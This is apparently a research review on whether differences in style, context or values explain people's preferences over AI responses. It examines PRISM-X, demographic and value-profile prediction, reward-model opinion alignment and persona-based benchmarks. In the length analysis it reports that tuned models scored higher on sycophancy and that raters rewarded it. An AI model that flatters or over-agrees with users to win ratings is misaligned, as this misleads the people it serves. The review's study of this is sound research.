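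This kind of similarity depends heavily on the subject and wording of two texts, and much less on which side they take, so the result is weak evidence that people hardly care whether a response fits their values. For example, if someone describes herself as a Christian who puts her family first, a response that argues for the existence of God and one that argues against it would both mention God and faith, and both might be rated as close to her description.

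The descriptions were often too general to distinguish people. Common themes were honesty, hard work and empathy, which people on both sides of the abortion debate would endorse.

The researchers' own checks confirm that the measure is weak. Participants said how well their chosen response reflected their values, and the correlation between their answers and the similarity measure was 0.03. We can work out roughly what this does to an estimate. Suppose that a response one standard deviation closer to someone's values really gained 20 points. If the measure's only connection with scores came through that correlation, the apparent effect would be:

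20 × 0.03 = 0.6 points

The researchers report three figures for this link, and even with the highest, 0.07, the effect would appear to be only 1.4 points. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because people gave these opinions only about responses they had chosen, and most of those opinions were favourable. Still, a very large effect of values could easily look negligible in this analysis. A better test would record the position each response takes on an issue such as abortion and compare it with the rater's own.

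### Inviting the same people back

A more direct way to find out whether individual tastes matter is to build models around them and let the same people judge the results. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the original participants in September 2025, almost two years after the first study. Each person compared four models without knowing which was which:

- **Untuned:** Llama 3.1 8B, as Meta had released it.
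- **Pooled tuning:** the same model after further training on everyone's PRISM scores together.
- **Individual tuning:** the same model trained on the same scores, but with ten learned vectors for each person that go in front of every prompt. These vectors are a weighted mixture of components that all users share, much like the shared features and personal weights that Barreto and colleagues proposed.
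- **Profile:** an untuned Llama model with a written description of the person in its instructions. For some participants this gave only demographic details, and for others it also included a summary of their earlier conversations and scores.

Participants held one conversation of each of the three original types and a fourth conversation about their emotional wellbeing. They wrote an opening prompt, saw a response from each model and picked a favourite. They chose the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time, the model with pooled tuning 28.5%, the untuned model 22.0% and the profile-based model 17.7%.

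Pooled tuning raised the share 6.5 percentage points above the untuned model's, and individual tuning added another 3.3, so most of the benefit came from other people's preferences. In the researchers' statistical model, which allows for occasional failures to generate a response, a person choosing between the two tuned models would pick the individually tuned one about 53% of the time. This difference was borderline statistically significant.

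When participants ranked all four models after longer conversations with them, the result for the same comparison was 51%, which is not a significant difference. They rated the individually tuned model 1.46 points higher than the pooled one on a scale from 0 to 100, a small but significant difference.

The written profiles made results worse, much as they had in *UXBench Pro*, and in both studies they led models to write shorter responses. In first choices, demographic details alone did about as well as a fuller description. Kirk and colleagues caution that their prompts were simple and their models small, so profiles may work better with leading commercial models.

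### How much of the advantage was length

Both tuned models had learned to write more. Their first responses averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the untuned model and 262 for the profile. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a response by 1.57, so the 49 extra characters over the untuned model should multiply the odds by 1.57^0.49, or about 1.25. Pooled tuning actually multiplied them by 1.31, so length could account for nearly all of its advantage.

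Kirk and colleagues' own adjustment gives a similar result. These are the odds that participants would choose each model, relative to the untuned one:

| Model | First choice | First choice, adjusted for length | Ranked best after the conversation | Ranked best, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tuning | 1.46 | 1.14 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Pooled tuning | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.19 |
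| Profile | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

After adjusting for length, people were about as likely to choose a first response produced with pooled tuning or the profile as one from the untuned model. Individual tuning kept a small advantage. The two tuned models wrote first responses of about the same length, so length can't explain the difference between them. The vectors must have captured something else about people's preferences, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was a taste, a recurring need or a value.

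The final rankings are harder to interpret. Individual and pooled tuning tied after an adjustment for total conversation length, but that adjustment may remove part of a real preference, because people may talk more to a model they like.

Here too, length reflects more than style. Another language model scored the conversations on four traits from 1 to 10. With length held constant, each extra point for specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher. A specific response gives concrete details that suit the user's situation, so this result favours the context view. Ratings were also 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and 1.1 points higher for each extra point for attempts to build a personal relationship. The tuned models scored higher than the others on all three traits.

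The fourth trait, how opinionated the model was, had no average effect on ratings. Participants differed widely over whether a model should reflect their values, so some could have rated opinionated models higher and others lower, but Kirk and colleagues don't report how much the effect varied between people.

### Why a small gain need not mean small differences

The narrow gap between individual and pooled tuning may mean that people want much the same from an assistant, but it has several other possible explanations. For example, the individual vectors relied on only about 49 scores per person, and those scores were nearly two years old. People's stated preferences had changed little in that time, with 92% agreeing that the instructions they had written for an ideal AI in 2023 still represented what they wanted. But it is easy to agree with one's own earlier words, and doing so doesn't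 show that the same person would still score responses the same way.

Participants weren't entirely consistent within a single session either. When they ranked the four models and then rated them a moment later, they gave their top-ranked model the highest rating only 69% of the time. Given this inconsistency, even a perfectly personalised model would often lose to another model.

Kirk and colleagues point out that a pooled model can also adapt to users without being given their identities, because a prompt contains information about its author. For example, someone who writes "Abortion is killing an innocent baby's life" reveals their position. A model that has learned to agree with users will give this person and an abortion-rights campaigner different answers, and may please both. The preference for sycophancy could therefore be partly a preference for responses that share the user's values.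 The responses were indeed more sycophantic in conversations about values and controversial subjects than in unguided ones. If so, pooled tuning was already catering to differences in values, and the gap between the two tuned models does not include those differences.

If individual tuning captures some values that the prompt doesn't reveal, its advantage should be larger in conversations about values and controversies. The estimates for first choices partly fit this prediction. Dividing the odds for individual tuning by the odds for pooled tuning gives 0.99 in unguided conversations, 1.11 on controversial subjects and 1.16 on values. But the ratio was highest, at 1.21, for emotional wellbeing, where a liking for a warm tone might matter as much as moral convictions. With 530 people and one conversation of each type per person, chance could also easily produce differences of this size between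 subjects.

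## Whether demographics or stated values predict what a person prefers

PRISM's self-descriptions are a poor measure of people's values, so researchers often use social groups as a stand-in. On average, religious and secular people hold different values, as do conservatives and liberals. If these differences cause people to disagree over AI responses, a model given someone's demographics should predict their choices better than one without them. In PRISM, adding demographics made predictions slightly worse, but PRISM has few scores per person and hardly any two people scored the same response. Other datasets allow a more thorough test.

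### The comparisons a fair test needs

Sociodemographic conditioning means giving a model a person's age, gender, country or similar attributes so that it can predict or serve that person's preferences. Researchers usually put these attributes in a line of text before the item to be rated, such as "hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree". The model then predicts the person's rating, either from what it already associates with such people or after training on many raters' judgements together with their attributes.

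To test whether rater attributes improve predictions, researchers need a baseline model that uses only the text, because people agree about many texts and a model can often predict a rating without information about the rater. They also need a model that uses the text and an arbitrary number identifying the rater. The number contains no information about social groups, but it lets the model learn each rater's habits, so the model's accuracy shows how predictable individual raters are.

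Finally, researchers need to test the model on people whose ratings were not in its training data. Suppose a dataset includes exactly one Pacific Islander man in his late forties who left education after high school, and he rates harshly. A model trained on some of his ratings can learn to associate this combination of attributes with low scores, and it will predict the rest of his ratings well. But it may be quite wrong about the next person who fits the description, because it learned the association from one man.

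### Small gains for known raters, almost none for new ones

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) made all of these comparisons. It combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States gave 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts. The raters judged how intimate or positive tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were, and whether conversations with an AI were safe. The study trained Llama 3 8B to predict each individual rating, using the same kind of output layer as a reward model, and repeated each experiment 30 times. The attributes were age, gender, race and education.

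| Information added to the text | Raters seen in training | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Four attributes | Small gain on all five tasks | Negligible gain |
| Identifier | Much larger gain | Negligible gain, as expected |
| Both | About the same as the identifier alone | Negligible gain |

The contrast between the two columns suggests that the attributes had helped by identifying individual raters. To check, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters whose combination of attributes was unique with raters whose combination was common. In the intimacy data, for example, 16 of the 261 raters were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, while many other combinations belonged to a single person. Attributes improved predictions mainly for the raters with unique combinations and brought no consistent or substantial gain for the others.

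The researchers mention another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgements more. A very old woman with a graduate degree, for instance, belongs to a generation in which few women could get one. But this wouldn't explain why the gain disappears for new raters.

The study is only indirect evidence about preferences over AI responses, because none of the participants chose between two responses. Only the safety task involved AI, and its raters judged whether a conversation was harmful, not whether they liked it. Two people can agree that an email is rude and still want different things from an assistant that helps them answer it.

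It also left out politics and religion, the two attributes closest to contested values, because not all five datasets recorded them. In four of the five tasks, the model tested on new raters had learned from between 86 and 354 people, which is a small number for learning how four attributes combine. Barreto and colleagues' bound shrinks to zero only as the number of raters grows, which is a reason to expect problems with so few raters, however many texts each person rates.

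### Stated politics predicts political opinions

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, included politics and religion among the rater attributes, and tested every model on raters who weren't in its training data. They compared predictions made with no information about the rater, with all the attributes in the dataset, with a sample of the rater's other ratings, and with a "value profile". The profile is a written list of values and beliefs that a language model infers from those same ratings.

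These are the percentages of ratings that a model predicted correctly, using the profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| What raters judged | Raters | No information | All attributes | Value profile | Other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions, US (OpinionQA) | 10,000 | 52.0 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 62.3 |
| Hate speech in comments | 864 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 |
| Toxicity of AI conversations (DICES) | 160 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
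| Political statements, UK | 259 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 25.8 | 27.9 |
| AI responses (PRISM) | 1,400 | 56.6 | 58.6 | 60.4 | 58.0 |

Attributes made a large difference only in OpinionQA, a set of Pew Research Center opinion surveys. Most of that gain came from politics. Knowing only a person's political ideology raised accuracy from 52.0% to 59.2%, and knowing only their party raised it to 57.1%. Religion raised it to 53.7% and race to 52.5%, while sex and income made almost no difference.

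Sorensen and colleagues count ideology as a demographic attribute, but people who describe themselves as conservative reveal something about their values. The OpinionQA result is therefore better evidence for stated values as a predictor than for demographics in the ordinary sense, such as age and sex. It is also unsurprising, since the survey questions are about opinions, and people who call themselves conservative tend to give conservative ones. In the hate speech data, the attributes that the researchers grouped as related to values raised accuracy only from 70.5% to 71.0%.

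OpinionQA also has far more raters than the other datasets. The British dataset asks for political opinions too, but the attributes barely helped there, even though they included political party. That dataset has 259 raters and only about 3,100 ratings, so the model may have had too few people to learn from. We can't tell from the table how much of the success in OpinionQA came from the subject and how much from the number of raters.

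PRISM is the only dataset in the table in which people chose between AI responses. The model predicted their choices with 58.9% accuracy when it had each person's written self-description and 58.4% when it had their stated priorities, compared with 56.6% when it had no information about them. The margins of error are about two percentage points, so these gains could be real or due to chance.

### What a value profile contains

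The value profiles improved predictions by about four points for hate speech and toxicity, where demographics didn't help. But the raters never stated their values. A language model wrote each profile from a person's past ratings, with instructions to list values or beliefs and permission to speculate. A summary of past ratings will help predict future ones whether they come from moral conviction, taste or habit, so the improvement doesn't show that values matter or that demographics are a poor guide to them.

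Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into groups with similar profiles. In the toxicity data, two groups were enough to preserve 60% of the useful information in people's ratings. One group's profile describes a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other's describes a strong reaction to overt negativity. The difference could be in values or in how bad a remark has to be before someone calls it toxic. When the researchers used four groups, age, gender, race, education and location were spread almost evenly across them.

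The groups in PRISM had descriptions such as "Appreciates simplicity" and "Appreciates nuanced and comprehensive answers". These describe style, or perhaps what people needed, so an accurate value profile may contain no values as this report uses the word.

A result from ValuePrism, a dataset of moral judgements, suggests how much values could help predict judgements if they were known and relevant. Each "rater" in the dataset is a single value, right or duty applied to a situation. A model predicted the judgements correctly 59.2% of the time without being given the value, right or duty, and 80.1% of the time with it. The gain would presumably be smaller for real people, who hold many values at once and may not apply them consistently.

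### Whose opinions reward models match

Developers use reward models to train assistants, so it matters whether these models favour some groups' opinions and whether a demographic prompt can change that. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) had seven openly available reward models score every possible answer to each question in OpinionQA and PRISM. Yang then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with real groups' answers. A match of 1 would mean the percentages were identical.

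The match with all PRISM respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, depending on the reward model. These figures are hard to interpret because they are affected by how widely a model's rewards are spread. Rewards are converted to percentages as in the Bradley-Terry formula, so rewards of 2 and 1 become 73% and 27%, but rewards of 4 and 2 become 88% and 12%, though the order is the same. A model with widely spread rewards will have more lopsided percentages and may match a divided public less well.

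The ranking of groups by how closely the models matched their opinions is more informative. It was fairly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 in OpinionQA. For income groups the correlation was 0.91, and for political parties 0.83. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Reward models can therefore share a lean towards some groups' opinions. But the responses here were survey answers, so this doesn't show that members of those groups would prefer the responses of an assistant trained with these reward models.

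Yang then tried three ways to steer the models towards a group: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a question about an attribute followed by its answer. The effect sizes were small (0.086, 0.148 and 0.064), and most models matched the target group better without steering.

Demographics do contain some useful information about these opinions. Sorensen and colleagues also used OpinionQA, and found that a model gained nine percentage points from them. Their result probably differs from Yang's because they trained their model to use the attributes, whereas Yang only prompted existing reward models. Yang collected most of the data in 2024, and newer reward models might respond better. Prompting with written profiles also made responses less popular in PRISM-X.

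Adding more attributes doesn't necessarily solve the problem, and *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that it can lower a model's agreement with human raters. By contrast, *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) argues that finer-grained attributes explain raters' perspectives better, and its method outperforms appending the attributes to the text. That method trains the model to connect attributes with judgements, so the two results needn't conflict.

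Even when a demographic prompt improves predictions, the reason may have little to do with the person's group. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) separates a prediction into a baseline for the whole crowd and an adjustment for the individual. The baseline shouldn't depend on who the rater is, yet models estimated it better when they had a rater's demographics. Without them, the models overestimated how much people agreed. A profile apparently helps in part by indicating that opinions differ. Researchers could test this by giving the model a random stranger's attributes and checking whether its predictions improve as much.

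### Groups that rate AI responses differently

There is also good evidence that groups judge AI responses differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Everyone's responses came from the same pool, so differences between groups can't come from different choices of topic, as they can in PRISM.

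Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages probably refer to the odds of giving a higher rating, because the statistical model behind them normally estimates odds. If 50% of women called a response toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that 45% of men did. That difference is real, but small for predicting how a particular man will rate a response.

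Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On toxicity, it was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among white participants and 0.44 among Black participants.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on different groups' ratings, using seven base models, and had GPT-4o-mini score the responses. Responses scored 0.035 lower for toxicity after training on women's ratings than on men's. They scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on white participants' ratings than on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant. However, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven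 times the difference between training on women's and men's ratings.

These experiments show that the choice of raters affects how an assistant behaves, but they don't show that people prefer an assistant trained on their own group's ratings, because no participants judged the trained models. Some of the differences may also reflect how strictly each group rated. Liberals gave the original responses lower scores for emotional awareness than conservatives did, and models trained on the stricter group's ratings scored higher.

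These differences probably appeared partly because of what the prompts were about. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) argues that disagreement depends on how a rater's identity relates to the group a text is about, not just on the rater's identity. A woman and a man may react differently to a sexist joke but identically to a complaint about a late train. This fits the view of a rating as a sum of products. If most texts in a dataset are like the complaint, the average effect of gender will be close to zero.

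Other studies have found conditions in which demographics are more useful. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a model that routes its predictions through components specialised by demographic group. The model works best when raters disagree a lot, their ratings differ clearly by group, and there are enough ratings. The paper notes that some disagreement may be noise, and suggests checking whether raters give the same item the same rating when they see it again.

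In *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026), a study of hate speech, demographics were most helpful for predicting ratings when raters had largely agreed about the training texts but disagreed about the test texts. The choice of labels also mattered, because dropping the middle one, "unclear", cut the typical amount of disagreement to 7.7% of its original level and left little for demographics to explain. Sorensen and colleagues reduced their hate speech ratings to two categories, so they may have removed some of the differences between groups before testing for them.

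### Why a group difference barely predicts individuals

A difference between groups can be statistically clear and still barely help predict what one person will choose. Suppose a study asks 1,000 older people and 1,000 younger people to choose between responses A and B, and 55% of the older people and 45% of the younger people prefer A. The gap is about 4.5 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a model given only each person's age group would be right at most 55% of the time, by predicting A for every older person and B for every younger person. Without their ages, it would be right 50% of the time.

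The first row of this table gives that example, and the others vary the percentages. The two groups are the same size throughout:

| Older people who prefer A | Younger people who prefer A | Accuracy without age | Accuracy with age | Agreement within a group | Agreement between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% | 55% | 54% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 68% | 32% |

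In the first row, two older people chosen at random agree 50.5% of the time, while an older and a younger person agree 49.5% of the time. People disagree with members of their own age group almost as often as with members of the other. The second row has the same ten-point gap, but knowing someone's age doesn't help predict their choice more accurately, because A is the best guess for both groups. A measure that gave credit for more accurate probabilities would detect the difference, which is one reason Sorensen and colleagues report such a measure alongside accuracy. Age is a good guide to an individual's choice only when the gap is as wide as in the third row.

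Real gaps tend to be closer to those in the first two rows. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled social media posts about US elections. The strongest link between a demographic attribute and a label was between political ideology and the speculation label, with a Cramér's V of 0.27. Cramér's V runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and for a yes-or-no label its square is the share of variation that the groups account for, which here is about 7%. For the hate speech label, ideology had a V of 0.17, or about 3%.

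Both results were highly significant, but the labels came from only 34 paid workers. The significance test treats every label as independent, though each worker supplied many. The five categories of ideology averaged about seven workers each, so one or two unusual people could make a whole category look different. Orlikowski and colleagues found the same problem in their models, where a trait of one person looked like a trait of a group.

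Expecting an individual to match their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. An assistant that gave every older user response A because of the first row would disappoint 45% of them.

### What demographic prediction can say about values

On the values view, demographics will help predict preferences only if people's values line up closely with their social groups, and often they don't. Suppose that, in the first row of the table, everyone who is religious prefers A and everyone else prefers B, so values determine every choice. If 55% of older people and 45% of younger people are religious, a model given only their ages will be right 55% of the time, while a model given their religion will always be right. In *Beyond Demographics*, age, gender, race and education failed to predict new raters' judgements. That is therefore weak evidence against the values view, but much stronger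 evidence against trying to serve people's values by asking for their age and gender.

Even when demographics correctly predict a difference in preferences, we also can't infer from that whether the difference comes from style, context or values. In Ali and colleagues' study, participants aged 51 to 60 rated responses 40.6% less helpful than the youngest participants did. The older participants may have had different ideas about gender. They may also have had less experience with chatbots, wanted advice for different situations, disliked the tone, or set a higher standard for calling anything helpful. Differences by education are ambiguous too, because education affects both which explanations people can follow and what they believe.

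To test whether values explain differences between demographic groups, researchers could ask people for their position on a specific issue, such as whether it is ever right to hit a dog, and then have them choose between responses that differ on that issue but match in length, tone and usefulness. If people's positions predicted their choices, and adding age and gender did not improve the prediction, values would probably explain any difference between the groups. OpinionQA has people's positions on hundreds of issues but no AI responses, while PRISM has AI responses but only general descriptions of people's beliefs.

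## What persona-based benchmarks measure

When existing datasets lack the information researchers need about real people, some researchers simulate users instead. They write a persona, a profile of a real or imaginary person, and have a language model judge responses in that person's place. The researchers know what each simulated user is supposed to want because they specified it.

Persona-based benchmarks can test whether an AI system can serve people with different preferences. But they can't show why real people disagree, because their designers decide in advance how much the personas differ in style, context and values.

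### From profile to score

In a persona-based benchmark, researchers usually write or sample personas, have a language model work out which responses each persona would prefer, and then score a system on how well it predicts or satisfies those preferences.

In an early example, *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 personas from individual records in a US Census Bureau survey, adding personality scores, core values and quirks. GPT-4 filled in details such as lifestyle and rejected inconsistent profiles. For prompts, the researchers started with the 8,011 opening prompts in PRISM, dropped very short ones and those without a question mark, and had GPT-4 remove any it judged wouldn't divide opinion. This left 3,868 prompts, or 48%.

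GPT-4 answered each prompt without seeing a persona, then rewrote its answer to reflect a persona's values. The researchers assumed that the persona would always prefer the rewritten version. When GPT-4 played the persona and compared the two, it chose the rewritten version 96% of the time. But GPT-4 had also written both versions, so this mainly shows that it is consistent in how it represents a persona's preferences.

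The researchers also recruited 80 people, each of whom imitated one of 20 personas. GPT-4's choices mostly agreed with theirs, with a high kappa of 0.6 to 0.8. But the participants were acting too, and a young atheist playing an elderly churchgoer may rely on the same stereotypes as GPT-4. The test shows that people and the model interpret a profile in similar ways, but not that someone who fits the profile would make the same choices.

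### What different personas contain

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses two very different sets of simulated users. Each user in the first set has two traits drawn from seven pairs of opposites, such as verbose or concise, formal or informal, and humorous or serious. This gives 84 possible users. In the second set, GPT-4o plays the 1,500 real PRISM participants, based on their survey answers. One participant's profile includes her age, religion and job status, a statement that she tries to be kind and honest, and a request for concise answers.

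*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on the facts of people's lives. It contains 1,000 personas with a total of over 20,000 preferences on subjects such as food, travel, hobbies and health. The system being tested has to infer these preferences from long conversation histories, in which users usually reveal them while doing something else. For example, an email that a user wants help with may mention what they like to eat.

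Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, combined survey answers about values with preferences about style. The personas in these benchmarks compare as follows:

| Simulated users | Style | Context | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castricato and colleagues | Personality and mannerisms | Age, disability, lifestyle | Core values |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, invented users | Two traits each | None | None |
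| Shenfeld and colleagues, PRISM participants | Requests about how an AI should respond | Age, job status, uses of AI | Self-description, religion |
| Jiang and colleagues | Conversational style | Health, work, relationships, habits | Values and beliefs |
| Ghate and colleagues | Four traits each | None | About 200 survey answers |

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) simulates users without giving them profiles. Each simulated user has a different set of weights on ten existing reward models, and the user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the models' scores. These users can disagree a great deal, but their disagreements aren't labelled as style, context or values.

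### Who decides how much simulated users disagree

The designers of a persona-based benchmark choose how much the personas differ in the weight they give to a feature, whereas researchers studying real people have to discover this. The designers also choose how much the responses differ in that feature.

All the systematic disagreement among Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated users is about style. GPT-4o played each user, and its instructions said only that the user prefers, for instance, formal and concise responses. The researchers also had GPT-4o write the responses to contrast in these traits. When they trained a model on the simulated choices and had GPT-4 describe the features it had learned, the descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were among the traits they had put in.

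In PersonalLLM, a single number controls the amount of disagreement. The researchers draw the ten weights at random from a distribution with a setting called α. When α is very small, each user follows one reward model almost exclusively. When it is large, everyone has nearly equal weights and so nearly the same preferences. For any two responses, the variance across users in the gap between their scores is proportional to:

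1 / (10α + 1)

Zollo and colleagues used an α of 0.05 for their main experiments. If they had chosen 1, the variance would have been about a seventh as large (1.5 / 11). *PAFO* (2026) draws 100 users by the same method, then tests a second group of 500 who each belong to one of five types with different tastes in style. Neither choice is based on a measurement of how much real users differ.

The choice of prompts matters just as much. Shenfeld and colleagues kept only PRISM prompts that they classed as controversial, 2,262 in total. By contrast, Zu found that only 3.3% of WildChat conversations were political. If simulated users disagree mostly about values on controversial prompts, we can infer little from this about people's other requests.

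Designers also tend to leave out preferences that people share. The instructions for simulating PRISM users tell the judge, "Don't focus on which response is better in general". In PERSONA, systems given no information about the persona produced an acceptable response only about 5% of the time. Jiang and colleagues discarded questions that a model could answer correctly without the conversation history. These choices make sense for testing personalisation, but they make a model tuned on pooled preferences look much less useful than it was in PRISM-X, where most of the benefit of tuning came from those preferences.

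A model's overall accuracy depends on the mix of preferences the benchmark's designers chose. PersonaMem-v2 has multiple-choice questions with four reasonable options, only one of which suits the user. Leading models chose it 37% to 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Across models, accuracy was 49% for preferences that fit a stereotype of the persona, 42% for neutral preferences and 33% for those that went against the stereotype. A larger share of preferences that go against the stereotype would therefore lower the overall score even if the models stayed the same. GPT-5 also generated and checked all the data, so "stereotypical" here means what GPT-5 associates with a kind of person.

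### EVALUESTEER

Ghate and colleagues designed EVALUESTEER to vary values and style independently. It tests whether reward models, including ordinary language models that act as judges, can pick the response that suits a particular user.

The values come from the World Values Survey. The researchers sorted about 94,000 respondents along two dimensions, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression values, which the 15,000-person survey behind Community Alignment also used. They then selected 18 respondents with different combinations of views and rewrote their answers as plain English statements.

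The style profiles cover four traits with two options each: verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or uncertain, and warm or cold. Pairing each of the 16 combinations with each of the 18 value profiles gives 288 users. The researchers chose these users for variety, but the survey's respondents were less evenly spread. Of those respondents, 41% were on the traditional and survival side, and only 13% combined traditional with self-expression values. Users' values are also unrelated to their style in the benchmark, which may not be true of real people.

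The researchers matched 24 survey questions with prompts from PRISM, such as "Do you consider family important?" For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote two responses that leaned towards opposite answers to the survey question, without mentioning the survey. It then rewrote them to contrast in each style trait. For each user, prompt and trait, the benchmark has six pairs:

| What differs between the responses | Number of pairs | Correct choice |
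|---|---|---|
| Values only | 2 | The response that fits the user's values |
| Style only | 2 | The response in the user's preferred style |
| Both, and one response suits the user in both ways | 1 | That response |
| Both, and each response suits the user in one way | 1 | The response that fits the user's values, if the instructions give no priority |

Ghate and colleagues' benchmark contains 165,888 comparisons (288 users × 24 prompts × four traits × six pairs). They class four of every six pairs as tests of values and two as tests of style. This ratio lets them study both, but it doesn't measure how often people's preferences differ because of values or style.

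The best of the six reward models had an accuracy of 42% with no information about the user and about 75% with the full profile, which contains some 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the statements relevant to the prompt, accuracy was over 99%. That figure was bound to be high, because the benchmark includes only conversations on which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly when given the relevant information. Still, the gap of roughly 25 points shows that reward models have difficulty picking out the relevant statements from a long profile, even when those statements make the correct choice clear.

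Without information about the user, the models favoured responses with secular values and, to a lesser extent, self-expression values. Most also favoured longer, colder and more difficult responses.

In the pairs where values and style conflict, models that had the full profile but no instructions about which to put first followed the user's style more often than the user's values. The gap averaged 33 percentage points, or about 66% to 34%, and reached 47 points at its largest. The full profile has far more statements about values than about style, so the researchers also tried a version with four of each, and the models still favoured style.

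This result comes from reward models rather than people's choices, so it is not direct evidence for the style view. The models may also have followed style partly because the style contrast was larger. Verbose responses averaged 218 words and concise ones 49, while a response meant to go against the user's values was sometimes only more neutral, as on abortion.

The result also matters for benchmarks with simulated users. If the model simulating the users tends to choose responses for their style, style will seem important even when the user profiles give style and values equal weight.

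### Whether simulated users choose as people do

Alongside the human experiment in PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, which let them compare simulated users with the real ones. GPT-4o worked from the person's demographics, description of their values and instructions for an ideal AI. In one version, it read the participant's conversations with the four models and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models and then ranked them.

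The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for opposite ones. Ignoring ties, half of (1 + tau) is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order. The comparison with people's own consistency uses the ratings that each participant gave just after ranking the models:

| Compared with a participant's ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
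|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Simulated user who held its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| Simulated user who read the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |

GPT-4o's 32% with a detailed profile (second row) is no better than a guess that ignores the person. The odds reported for the human rankings suggest that participants ranked the individually tuned model first about a third of the time, so always naming that model would have done about as well.

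Simulated users predicted average preferences much better than individual ones. The four models' overall popularity among simulated users had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with their popularity among people. But there were only four models to rank, and personalisation depends on how individuals differ, which a simulation can miss even when it gets the average right.

The order of the conversations also affected GPT-4o's rankings. When it held the conversations itself, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. People did so 24% and 29% of the time. The order was random, so this bias adds noise unrelated to the persona. Shenfeld and colleagues reduced this problem by showing each pair of responses in both orders and averaging the results.

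The simulated users also chose different subjects from real people. They often discussed familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Abortion, immigration to the UK and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians came up only in conversations with real people. A benchmark that lets simulated users choose the subject may therefore leave out some of the most divisive ones.

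Kirk and colleagues caution that they used a simple method, and that newer simulators may do better. But more recent models have shown a similar weakness in answering surveys. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey, with 500 from each of 28 countries. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each persona, then compared the answers with those of the real person:

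| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the profile, as a share of the variance in people's answers | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answers | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The models' answers depended on the profile about two to three times as much as people's answers did. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. A model tends to give the expected answer for a profile, but people with that profile often give different answers.

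Over-determination is especially strong for values. The profiles included answers to a questionnaire about personal values. These answers accounted for about a third of the explained variance in people's responses, more than half in Gemini's and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's. Multiplying each share by the total explained variance gives about 0.06 for people and at least 0.31 for each model. By this rough calculation, values explained about five times as much of the variance in simulated responses as in real ones.

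These were survey questions, so the responses couldn't differ in length or tone. In EVALUESTEER they could, and the models' choices favored style over values. A simulation can therefore exaggerate the importance of style or values, depending on what its designers give the model to respond to.

Running the same persona repeatedly added only 12% as much variation as profiles leave unexplained among people. In a preference dataset made this way, nearly all disagreement would seem to come from the profiles, with little sign of individual quirks or ordinary inconsistency.

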